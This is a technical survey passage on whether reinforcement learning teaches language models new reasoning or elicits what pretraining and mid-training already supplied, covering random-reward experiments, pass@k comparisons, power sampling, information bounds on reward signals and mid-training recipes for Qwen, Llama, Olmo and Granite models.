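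The AIME 2025 questions are newer than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so they provide a check on the original experiment. Random rewards raised the model's score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage over the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### Random rewards as a probe

Mao and colleagues used random rewards to measure how easily a model can improve without being told which answers are correct. They took OLMo 2 checkpoints from different stages of development and trained them on newly generated arithmetic word problems. Because the problems were new, leaked test questions cannot explain all of the gains, though the model may have seen similar problems.

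One experiment challenges Chen and colleagues' explanation. It trained two checkpoints on the same stored attempts with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. When the mid-training checkpoint had generated the attempts, it gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, while the pretraining checkpoint gained 2.9. Both checkpoints were trained on the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so the difference must come from the checkpoints themselves.

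Selection made a bigger difference with attempts from the earlier checkpoint. The later checkpoint's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while its average gain was only 4.5 points. The best run shows that such a large gain is possible, but identifying that run requires the correct answers.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction evidently supplied something that the reward did not, perhaps by getting the model to practise its usual way of writing solutions. Mao and colleagues accept that the improvement may be superficial. For example, the model may have become more reliable at producing answers it could already find.

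Random rewards were also unreliable during mid-training. Across 12 checkpoints from that stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points. At the end of pretraining, random rewards added 4.3 points on average, while correct rewards added 79.5. Random rewards, which carry no information about the answers, therefore produced only 5% of the gain from correct rewards for this OLMo checkpoint on new arithmetic problems, compared with 74% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500.

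## Repeated sampling: what the base model could already do

Rewards that carry no information about the answers can only make a model do more of what it already does. Such rewards worked with Qwen, which suggested that its base models could solve more problems than their scores showed. A direct test is to give a base model many attempts at each problem and count the problems it solves at least once. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on mathematics, programming and visual problems. RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but after tens or hundreds of attempts their base models caught up and usually overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, without teaching them new ways to reason.

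### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, the researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights against versions that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva, a test with many physics problems, and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, another American competition. On Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model led its RL version by about 9 points at k = 128. Two stronger RL models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, initially led their base models by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In the programming and visual comparisons, the starting models had already been fine-tuned, and they also overtook their RL versions.

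Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, and kept 821 others for testing. These are the scores, in per cent, as their GRPO run went on:

| Stage | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
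| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, pass@1 had more than doubled on all three sets, while pass@256 had barely changed. At k = 256, the base model led by only 0.8 points on the held-out problems, or about 7 problems out of 821, and it still trailed the RL model on MATH-500. Models trained with five other RL methods also scored slightly higher than the base model there. So the base model doesn't always overtake the RL model within 256 attempts, although Yue and colleagues imply in their summary that it does so everywhere once k is large. By step 450, the base model led on all three sets, including by 5.2 points on the held-out problems.

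The models before and after RL mostly solved the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The SimpleRL-Zoo version solved 19, all among those 23. On about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL version solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL model's solutions, though this check covered just two AIME problems.

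RL usually makes a model's answers less varied, which could explain why extra attempts help it less. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the RL model's temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of sampling, until its output was as varied as the base model's. The RL model improved slightly, but the base model still did better at large k.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%. A high pass@1,024 on AIME is therefore weak evidence of reasoning. Programming problems provide better evidence, because code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

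Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with a pass rate above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, each model had solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25, and the RL model to 23 of its 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without writing any reasoning. The base model had a sound solution to 5 of the 6 hard problems they could judge, and the RL model to 4 of 6. These counts support their conclusion, but the AIME sample is very small.

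Even human readers can be too lenient when they grade solutions. Yue and colleagues print as correct a base-model solution to a problem about a town of 900 residents and the things they own. The solution should compute 195 + 367 + 562 + 900 = 2,024 and subtract 905 to get 1,119. The model writes 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905, but the two errors cancel and it reaches the right answer, 73. Its method is sound, so whether it solved the problem depends on how strict the grader is about arithmetic.

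Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, repeated the comparison with a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that DAPO's developers had trained further with RL. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they used an 8-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek to judge each one several times.

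With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. With the stricter measure, the RL model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the base model. It was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model soon produced sound solutions too, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva. The result held whether the researchers required one favourable judgement, a majority or all of them. They also checked some of the hardest cases by hand, but acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes. The judge may also accept solutions more readily if they are written in the style of a reasoning model, which would favour the RL model.

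Rewarding right answers can improve reasoning because sound reasoning reaches them more often than faulty reasoning does. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions are sound, and that sound solutions give the right answer 90% of the time and faulty ones 20%. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Sound solutions then have an average advantage of 0.90 − 0.41 = +0.49, and faulty ones 0.20 − 0.41 = −0.21. Wen and colleagues prove that the average advantage is always positive for sound solutions and negative for faulty ones, assuming sound reasoning is more likely to give the right answer.

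The reward has less effect once nearly all the answers are correct, because a group of attempts with identical rewards gives no gradient. After 180 steps of a training run by Wen and colleagues, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those solutions still contained faulty reasoning.

### Longer training

Another reply is that RL runs have been too short and too narrow. Mingjie Liu and colleagues made this argument in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They suspected that earlier experiments had often trained on mathematics alone and stopped before the model had begun to explore. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team found new reasoning patterns after training but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron, another 2025 RL project, whose developers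 reported significant improvements in pass@k for k up to 1,024, with a persistent lead on recent programming problems.

Longer training alone did not extend what the model could solve in Yue and colleagues' run. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the held-out ones, while pass@256 fell on both. At 128 problems per step, the run went through its 2,000 problems about 29 times, so the later steps probably taught the model mainly about those problems. Raising the number of attempts per problem in training from 8 to 32 improved pass@128 slightly. If longer training does extend what a model can solve, a wider range of problems and more exploration may matter more than the number of steps.

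### Better answers without training

If RL mainly makes already likely solutions more likely, a different way of sampling from the base model should have a similar effect. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. They used α = 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

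The usual way to favour likely text is to lower the temperature, which applies the power to one token at a time. Power sampling applies it to whole solutions, which can give a different result. Suppose opening A leads to one solution with a probability of 40%, and opening B leads to three solutions with 20% each. With α = 2, power sampling gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it favours A. Low-temperature sampling squares the total probability of each opening, regardless of how that probability is split among solutions. This gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so it favours B.

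Nobody can calculate the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the method by repeated rewriting. The sampler writes 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It replaces the old text x with the new text x′ with probability

min{1, [p(x′)^α g(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α g(x′ | x)]}

Here p is the base model's probability for a text, and g(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. The g terms correct for the sampler proposing some texts more often than others. After ten rounds, the sampler writes another 192 tokens and starts again, and it can still change earlier parts.

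The table gives some of Karan and Du's results as percentages. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, and GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
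| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On MATH-500, power sampling gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 87% of the gain from GRPO. Lowering the temperature, a standard sampling setting, was enough to give 67%. The GRPO models had trained only on MATH, which helps explain why power sampling beat them at programming. GRPO also barely improved the Phi model at mathematics and made it worse at programming, so beating GRPO on Phi is weak evidence for power sampling.

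Power sampling uses no verdicts. Apart from a few bits for the choice of settings, all the information it uses is already in the base model's probabilities. On these tests, the more probable of two solutions must often have been the correct one.

The price is a slower answer. The expected number of tokens is about NT²/4B, where N is the number of rewriting rounds per block, T the length of the answer and B the block size. Compared with ordinary sampling, the cost is higher by a factor of

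NT / 4B = (10 × 679) / (4 × 192) = 8.84

for the average answer to MATH-500, which was 679 tokens long. Karan and Du estimate that this is roughly the cost of generating attempts for one pass of GRPO over as many problems, with 8 attempts at each. But a developer pays for GRPO once, while power sampling costs extra on every question. The factor also grows with the length of the answer, and with the same settings it would be about 130 for a 10,000-token solution.

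Researchers have since tried to reduce the computation this sampler needs. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, argue that the original wastes computation by rewriting at random positions, so their method rewrites mainly where the model is uncertain about the next token. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a faster sampler that matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test.

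Harder problems are a more serious difficulty. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested power sampling on Qwen3 base models, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. On MATH-500, it raised the 4-billion-weight model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL reached 84.4%. The gain from power sampling is smaller than Karan and Du's partly because the baseline was sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already favours likely text. On AIME 2024, power sampling brought no improvement: it scored 9.6%, against 10.0% for standard sampling and 23.1% for the RL model. On AIME 2025, it scored 13.8%, about the same as always choosing the most likely token.

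Power sampling also left more AIME answers unfinished (22.4%, up from 12.2%) and more stuck in repetition (13.1%, up from 6.7%). Language models assign high probability to repeated text, so favouring likely text may encourage repetition. The sampler may also contribute. Zhang and colleagues divided the longer answers into 16 blocks, the same number Karan and Du used, so each block could hold up to 512 tokens but still got only ten rounds of rewriting. Their result shows that this approximation fails on AIME, but not how well exact power sampling would do.

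### How few bits a higher pass rate needs

The least change that training must make to a model's outputs follows from the definition of KL divergence. Take one problem, and let Q be the base model's distribution over complete answers and P the trained model's. Training raises the pass rate from p to q. Separating the correct answers (+) from the incorrect ones (−) splits the divergence into three parts:

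D(P‖Q) = d + q D(P₊‖Q₊) + (1−q) D(P₋‖Q₋)

d = q log₂(q/p) + (1−q) log₂[(1−q)/(1−p)]

The last two terms of the first line measure changes within each group, such as a preference for one correct solution over another. They cannot be negative, so d is the minimum. Training achieves this minimum when it multiplies the probability of every correct answer by q/p and that of every incorrect answer by (1−q)/(1−p).

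The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, gives R1-Zero's rise on AIME 2024 as 15.6% to 71.0%, where the revised version gives 77.9%. With the earlier figure,

d = 0.71 log₂(0.71/0.156) + 0.29 log₂(0.29/0.844) = 1.55 − 0.45 = 1.1 bits

The revised figure gives 1.4 bits. To produce the earlier rise, the model would have to make each correct answer 4.6 times as likely and each incorrect one about a third as likely.

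Another reason these are lower bounds is that the two pass rates are averages over 30 problems. If the pass rate on every problem rose from 15.6% to 71%, the minimum would be 1.1 bits per problem. But if the base model always solved 15.6% of the problems and had a one-in-a-billion chance of solving each of the others, and RL made it always solve a further 55.4%, each newly solved problem would need log₂(1,000,000,000) = 29.9 bits. That averages 16.6 bits per problem over the whole test.

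Repeated sampling helps distinguish these cases. If a model solves a problem about once in 256 attempts, 8 bits are enough to pick out the successful one. Yue and colleagues' base model solved 67.2% of its 2,000 training problems within 256 attempts. Even if training had to store a separate 8-bit pointer for each of these 1,344 problems, it would need fewer than 11,000 bits, while the 450-step run produced 460,800 verdicts.

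Training does not need separate information about every problem, because one learned habit can help the model solve many. During the first 150 steps of that run, accuracy rose by 16.2 points on the training problems and by 14.9 points on the held-out problems, even though the rewards gave no information about the latter. Most of what the model had learned by then must have been general.

Zhang and colleagues isolated one such habit. Their RL model nearly always began its answers to AIME problems with "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model began in many different ways. When they forced only the first word of the base model's answers to be "Alright", its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain from RL. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes at most 17 bits, and they used the same token for all 120 problems.

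### Search costs more than storage

An extremely rare success takes many attempts to find but few bits to store. At pass rate p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, while making success certain requires log₂(1/p) bits.

| Starting pass rate | Bits to make success certain | Average attempts to the first success | Chance of any success in a 16-attempt group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.6% | 2.7 | 6.4 | 93% |
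| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 1 million | 0.0016% |
| 1 in a billion | 30 | 1 billion | 0.0000016% |

Each additional bit doubles the expected number of attempts needed to find a correct answer, so at very low pass rates the obstacle is finding a success rather than storing the information it provides. The 30 bits in the last row would fit in two of the 16-bit numbers in Morris and colleagues' 13-parameter adapter, but a success would take about a billion attempts on average. R1-Zero's whole run had only 5.3 million episodes, and if it had spent all of them on one such problem, it would have had about a 0.5% chance of at least one success. A billion attempts of 10,000 tokens each come to 10 trillion tokens, about two-thirds of the amount of text on which DeepSeek pretrained the base model.

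In *Verification with Transfer*, Yueksel (2026) proves by how much outside information can shorten such a search. If each check returns only "right" or "wrong", finding an answer that is equally likely to be any string of b bits can take 2ᵇ − 1 checks. Each well-chosen bit from another source, such as a related but easier problem, roughly halves this number. With 20 such bits, finding a 30-bit answer takes at most 1,023 checks.

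Easier problems may help RL in the same way. A habit the model learns on problems it solves one time in ten can raise its chances on problems it has never solved, until it starts earning rewards on those too. For this to work, the problems must share something the model can learn. In one of Yueksel's experiments, a small neural network used all the information it received when the hidden pattern had 5 dimensions, but none of it when the pattern had 11.

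### Possible and usable

A correct solution that appears once in a thousand attempts is of little use to someone who can't recognise it. If a base model had a 15.6% chance of solving each AIME problem on each attempt, eight attempts would include a correct one 74% of the time, slightly more often than R1-Zero's original 71% with a single attempt. But someone would still have to pick the correct attempt, which can take up to 3 bits of information per problem. A person with a new problem has no answer key, and a vote among the attempts works only if the correct answer is the most common. RL stores this information in the weights, so it is available for every later question.

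Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. The claim that the base model "could already" solve a problem is meaningful only because they kept k to a practical size, at most 1,024 in most of their tests. At that k, the evidence supports them on most of the problems they tested, subject to Wen and colleagues' objection about faulty reasoning. It does not show that RL could never take a model further.

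In 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether RL discovers new capabilities or elicits what pretraining had already taught. Lambert's lecture, which covers models released up to April of that year, lists this as an open question. It is hard to settle with public models because outsiders rarely know everything in their pretraining data, so some researchers have turned to small models whose training data they control completely.

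In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that a base model can recover most of the gain from RL by taking a small share of its tokens from the RL-trained model. They ran the two models side by side and compared each one's likeliest next token. Where these tokens matched, the base model sampled as usual. Where the tokens differed, which was at only about 4% of positions, the researchers used the RL model's choice. This raised accuracy on the 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the RL model. The hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%.

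A few changed tokens can change everything that follows. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248, and the 4% that were inserted came to about 250 tokens. When Zhang and colleagues instead inserted the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement, after the same opening word, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the particular choices the RL model had learned, and less random sampling alone could not have produced it.

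When both had 256 attempts at each problem, the hybrid also solved more of the AIME problems than the RL model, 67.5% compared with 61.4%. This shows that a model can have most of RL's accuracy without losing as much variety as the RL model did. The hybrid is not a practical replacement, though, because both models must run at every step.

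## Qwen, Llama and mid-training: preparing a model to learn from rewards

If RL mostly strengthens solutions that a base model already produces sometimes, the same training should help some base models much more than others. *OctoThinker* notes that nearly all successful small-scale attempts to copy DeepSeek's method used Alibaba's Qwen models, while Meta's Llama models were much harder to improve.

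### Two models and a number game

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on a game called Countdown. Each model has about 3 billion weights. In Countdown, the player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides a few given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game needs little mathematical knowledge, so a difference between the models should mostly reflect how they search for an answer.

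Both models were trained for 250 updates, each on 256 problems with four attempts per problem, for a total of about 256,000 episodes. Both started with similarly low accuracy. Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate from about step 30, and it finished at about 60% accuracy, while Llama finished at about 30%. Because the models started at similar accuracy, the first rewards carried about as much information for one as for the other, so the difference more likely came from what their successful attempts contained.

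Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, to count four habits in the models' answers: verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before RL, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama-3.2-3B, and even more often than a Llama model with 70 billion weights. During RL, verification and backtracking became more common in Qwen's answers as its accuracy rose, but stayed rare in Llama's.

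To find out whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers gave Llama a short round of SFT before RL. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 1,000 example solutions in each version of the training set. After training on examples that included backtracking, Llama improved under RL about as much as Qwen, or more. Two control sets contained no reasoning: one left the space for it empty, and the other filled it with placeholder tokens to match the length of the real examples. With these, Llama reached only 30–35%, so longer answers alone were not enough.

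Gandhi and colleagues found that solutions that showed the habits but ended in a wrong answer prepared Llama for RL as well as correct solutions did, so the examples did not need to show Llama how to win the game. They presumably made it try several combinations within one attempt, and RL then reinforced the attempts that worked. When the examples contained all four habits, RL made backtracking and verification more common and the other two rarer. Choosing which of four habits to strengthen takes only 4 bits, though learning when to use them takes more.

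Because these examples all came from Countdown, the researchers also tried mathematical web pages. They sorted the pages by whether they showed the habits and had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. They then trained two versions of Llama, each on 8.3 million tokens of one kind. After RL, the version trained on pages with the habits performed about as well as Qwen, while the other made limited progress. The researchers had explicitly asked for the habits when having the first set rewritten, so some of the habits may have come from Qwen and not from the web. At 3 bits per token, each version's training text held up to 25 million bits, about 100 times as many as the verdicts could supply.

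### Ten base models

A model need not show these habits visibly before RL. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, applied GRPO to ten base models with the same training settings, using about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH for each. All ten improved. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Base model | MATH-500 before RL | MATH-500 after RL | Average of six tests before RL | Average of six tests after RL |
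|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.2 | 15.8 | 5.3 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.6 | 23.0 | 10.6 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 19.4 | 39.6 | 11.3 | 29.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 43.6 | 70.6 | 27.6 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 | 78.2 | 40.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.6 | 80.2 | 37.2 | 59.5 |

The last columns also show that the 40.3% Morris and colleagues listed for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B in their 13-parameter experiment is the base model's score.

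Llama's average rose by 11.4 points, not far behind Qwen2.5-7B's 14.9. But more than half of Llama's improvement came from the grade-school problems in GSM8K, and its AIME 2024 score, averaged over 32 attempts, stayed at 0.2%. Zeng and colleagues also gave the weaker models simpler prompts and training problems matched to their ability. They report that RL fails when the problems are too hard for the base model.

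During RL, verification and backtracking in Mistral-Small-24B rose from almost 0% of answers to about 50%. This is evidence against a strong reading of the Countdown result, that RL can strengthen only habits a base model already shows often. A habit that appears in one answer in a thousand can easily be missed in a small sample. But in one pass through 8,000 problems with eight attempts at each, it would appear about 64 times, and RL could reinforce it if those attempts succeeded more often than others. The RL version of Mistral-Small-24B also stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 with up to 128 attempts per problem, unlike the RL versions of the Llama and Qwen models that Yue and colleagues tested.

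Qwen's advantage may come partly from pretraining on text that resembles the test. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 base models did about 60% better without the usual conversation format in the prompt, which suggests that Alibaba had pretrained them on questions joined directly to their answers. Extra mathematical pretraining also raised the performance that Llama-3.2-3B could reach with RL.

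### OctoThinker's two stages

*OctoThinker* set out to make Llama learn from RL as well as Qwen does. In its first comparison, Llama-3.2-3B typically wrote a boxed answer immediately and then repeated itself until it hit the 4,096-token limit. RL on about 8,000 MATH problems improved it only slightly and made it worse on GSM8K. Under the same training, Qwen2.5-3B improved on both easy and hard tests, and its correct answers grew steadily longer.

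The researchers then tried different kinds of mid-training data, using 20 billion tokens each time and the same RL afterwards. One collection of mathematical web pages led to large gains after RL, while another brought little improvement and did not stop the repetition. Adding long worked solutions, which may include self-correction, helped more but made RL unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and answers that quickly grew longer. A more detailed prompt and raising the length limit in stages from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens both reduced the instability. Short worked solutions helped only when about 1% of the mixture was instruction-following data.

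The final recipe had two stages. The first used 200 billion tokens, of which 72.5% came from mathematical web pages, 10% from general web pages, 5% from question-and-answer text and the rest from mathematical code. The second used 20 billion tokens with a falling learning rate, and the researchers ran it in three versions. Each had 55% mathematical web pages, 30% worked problems, 10% instruction-following data and 5% general web pages. The worked problems had short solutions in one version, long solutions in another and a mixture in the third.

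Before RL, the 3-billion-weight Llama model averaged 10.6% on four mathematics tests. The first stage raised this to 21.7%, and the second to 23.5% with long solutions, 25.5% with short ones and 27.3% with the mixture. After RL, the long-solution version went from the lowest score of the three to the highest. It performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B and consistently better than the original Llama, while the other two were slightly behind Qwen.

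A separate run of 100 billion tokens gave a similar result. Checkpoints at 70 and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before RL, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better afterwards. *Olmo 3* also found that the mid-training data can determine whether a model learns to write longer reasoning during RL, and its developers use short RL runs to compare data mixtures. Zeng and colleagues found that SFT on conventional worked solutions quickly raised a base model's accuracy before RL but lowered the accuracy it reached after RL, apparently because the model explored less.

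### From one success in 10,000 to one in 10

Mid-training can raise the pass rate and leave RL less to change. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time. It then solves the whole problem with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. RL can reinforce a good final step only in the rare attempts where the other nine steps are also right. Next-token training on worked solutions corrects the model at every token, so a single example can improve all ten steps. If this training raises the probability of each step to 80%, the pass rate becomes 0.8¹⁰, or about 1 in 10.

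| | Pass rate of 1 in 10,000 | Pass rate of 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average episodes per success | 10,000 | 10 |
| Average bits per episode | 0.0015 | 0.47 |
| Episodes needed to gather one bit | 679 | 2.1 |
| 16-episode groups with at least one success | 0.16% | 81% |
| Bits needed to make success certain | 13.3 | 3.3 |

If the model did not improve, a run of 256,000 episodes, the size of the Countdown runs, would produce about 26 successes and 380 bits of information at the lower pass rate, and 25,600 successes and 120,000 bits at the higher rate. Mid-training has also supplied ten of the 13.3 bits the model needed to solve this problem every time.

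Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B show both effects. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) mid-trained seven base models on about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code, science and general text. On 200 MATH-500 problems held out of RL, mid-training raised Llama's pass rate from 2.6% to 43.1%, and RL then raised it to about 66%. A verdict carries 0.17 bits at a pass rate of 2.6% and 0.99 bits at 43.1%. By the divergence formula from the previous section, reaching 66% requires a change of at least 2.6 bits per problem from 2.6%, but at least 0.15 bits from 43.1%.

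This remaining change is in the model's outputs, and RL moves the weights by about the same amount with or without mid-training. In Granite-3.3, an IBM model with 8 billion weights, mid-training moved the weights by 17.5% of their overall size. RL moved them by 0.03% after mid-training and 0.04% without it. The learning rate and number of updates probably determine most of the distance RL moves the weights, regardless of how much the model has left to learn.

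### Dividing the credit

These results invite an objection. If mid-training supplies the skill through dense data, a gain that developers attribute to RL belongs partly to mid-training.

The simplest way to estimate how much each training stage contributes is to test the model after each one. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, did this for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model. Its MATH-500 score was 0.1% after pretraining, 35.7% after mid-training and 51.2% after the stage that trains it to handle longer texts. In a separate evaluation, RL raised the score from 52.3% to 84.9%, so by this measure RL contributed about 33 of the final 85 points.

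Kou and colleagues also traced the word "wait", which many reasoning models write before reconsidering a step. Mid-training, whose data included examples of long reasoning, raised Olmo 3's use of the word from about 0.04 to 4 times per 1,000 tokens. RL then raised it from about 5 to about 12.7. In 18 RL runs on base models that lacked the word, it stayed rare in 17, even though accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points across all 18.

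Subtracting scores can mislead, though, because a base model may be able to solve a problem and still fail to answer in the expected form. This is probably part of the reason Olmo 3 scored 0.1% after pretraining. Before any further training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.5% on MATH-500 in Runwal and colleagues' test, 13.6% in Zeng and colleagues' and 20.8% in *OctoThinker*, where the prompt included four worked examples. RL appears to add 59 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score in Kou and colleagues' evaluation but 17 in Zeng and colleagues', mainly because the starting scores differed (16.9% and 63.6%).

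Some of what a model learns in mid-training doesn't show in its test scores until after RL. Runwal and colleagues mid-trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and code and another on mathematics, code and science, then gave both the same RL on mathematics and code. On GPQA, a science test, the first version rose from 19.5% to 23.1% and the second from 21.0% to 34.0%. The second version gained 13 points during RL, but about 9 of them depended on the science data. Both versions started below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they were probably failing to answer properly, which would have hidden any difference in knowledge. *OctoThinker*'s long-solution version is another example of preparation whose benefit appeared only after RL. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore proposes choosing mid-training data for the skills and habits that RL can later combine and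 strengthen, instead of for the score before RL.

A better comparison tests a model with neither mid-training nor RL, with each alone, and with both. Runwal and colleagues come close with Granite-3.3. They report that RL without mid-training finished about 37 points lower in mathematics, 14 in programming and 5 in science than RL after it. The approximate figures in the third column come from these differences.

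| Subject | Neither stage | RL only | Mid-training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9.0 | about 14 | 48.8 | 51.3 |
| Programming | 2.1 | about 4 | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Science | 22.6 | about 47 | 29.1 | 51.5 |

Mid-training accounts for most of the gain in mathematics, whichever stage is counted first. In science, RL accounts for most of the gain, although some of it may come from learning to answer multiple-choice questions properly. The science result may also be specific to Granite, since RL without mid-training lowered the GPQA scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In programming, RL added about 2 points on its own and 7 after mid-training, so about 5 points came from combining the two stages.

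The comparison is also unfair to RL. Runwal and colleagues selected the mathematics problems for RL by testing the mid-trained Granite model and keeping those it solved exactly once in 16 attempts. These problems suit that model but are probably almost impossible for the base model. Zeng and colleagues doubled Llama-3.1-8B's average score with RL alone, using problems that suited it. In a fair test, researchers would choose problems separately for each starting model, check that each model can answer in the required form, and include a version that uses RL's share of the computing for more mid-training instead.

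Other comparisons isolate one part of the preparation. Gandhi and colleagues' two sets of rewritten web pages had the same format and length, so the difference after RL can be credited to the habits in the text. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) applied the same RL to versions of Llama 3 8B with different mid-training. The version trained on text with added reasoning did substantially better than one trained on the raw text. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) varies when the model trains on one set of artificial puzzles, either in a separate stage or mixed into pretraining and RL.

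Training a model on its own solutions tests whether mid-training has to add new skills from outside. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solve GSM8K problems in several ways, following the mathematician George Pólya's advice on problem-solving, and trained it on those solutions before RL. After RL, the model solved 59.7% of MATH-500 problems when given two attempts at each, compared with 56.5% after RL alone. Some of the benefit of mid-training can therefore come from rearranging what a model already knows, but the gain of about 3 points is small compared with the gains from outside data.

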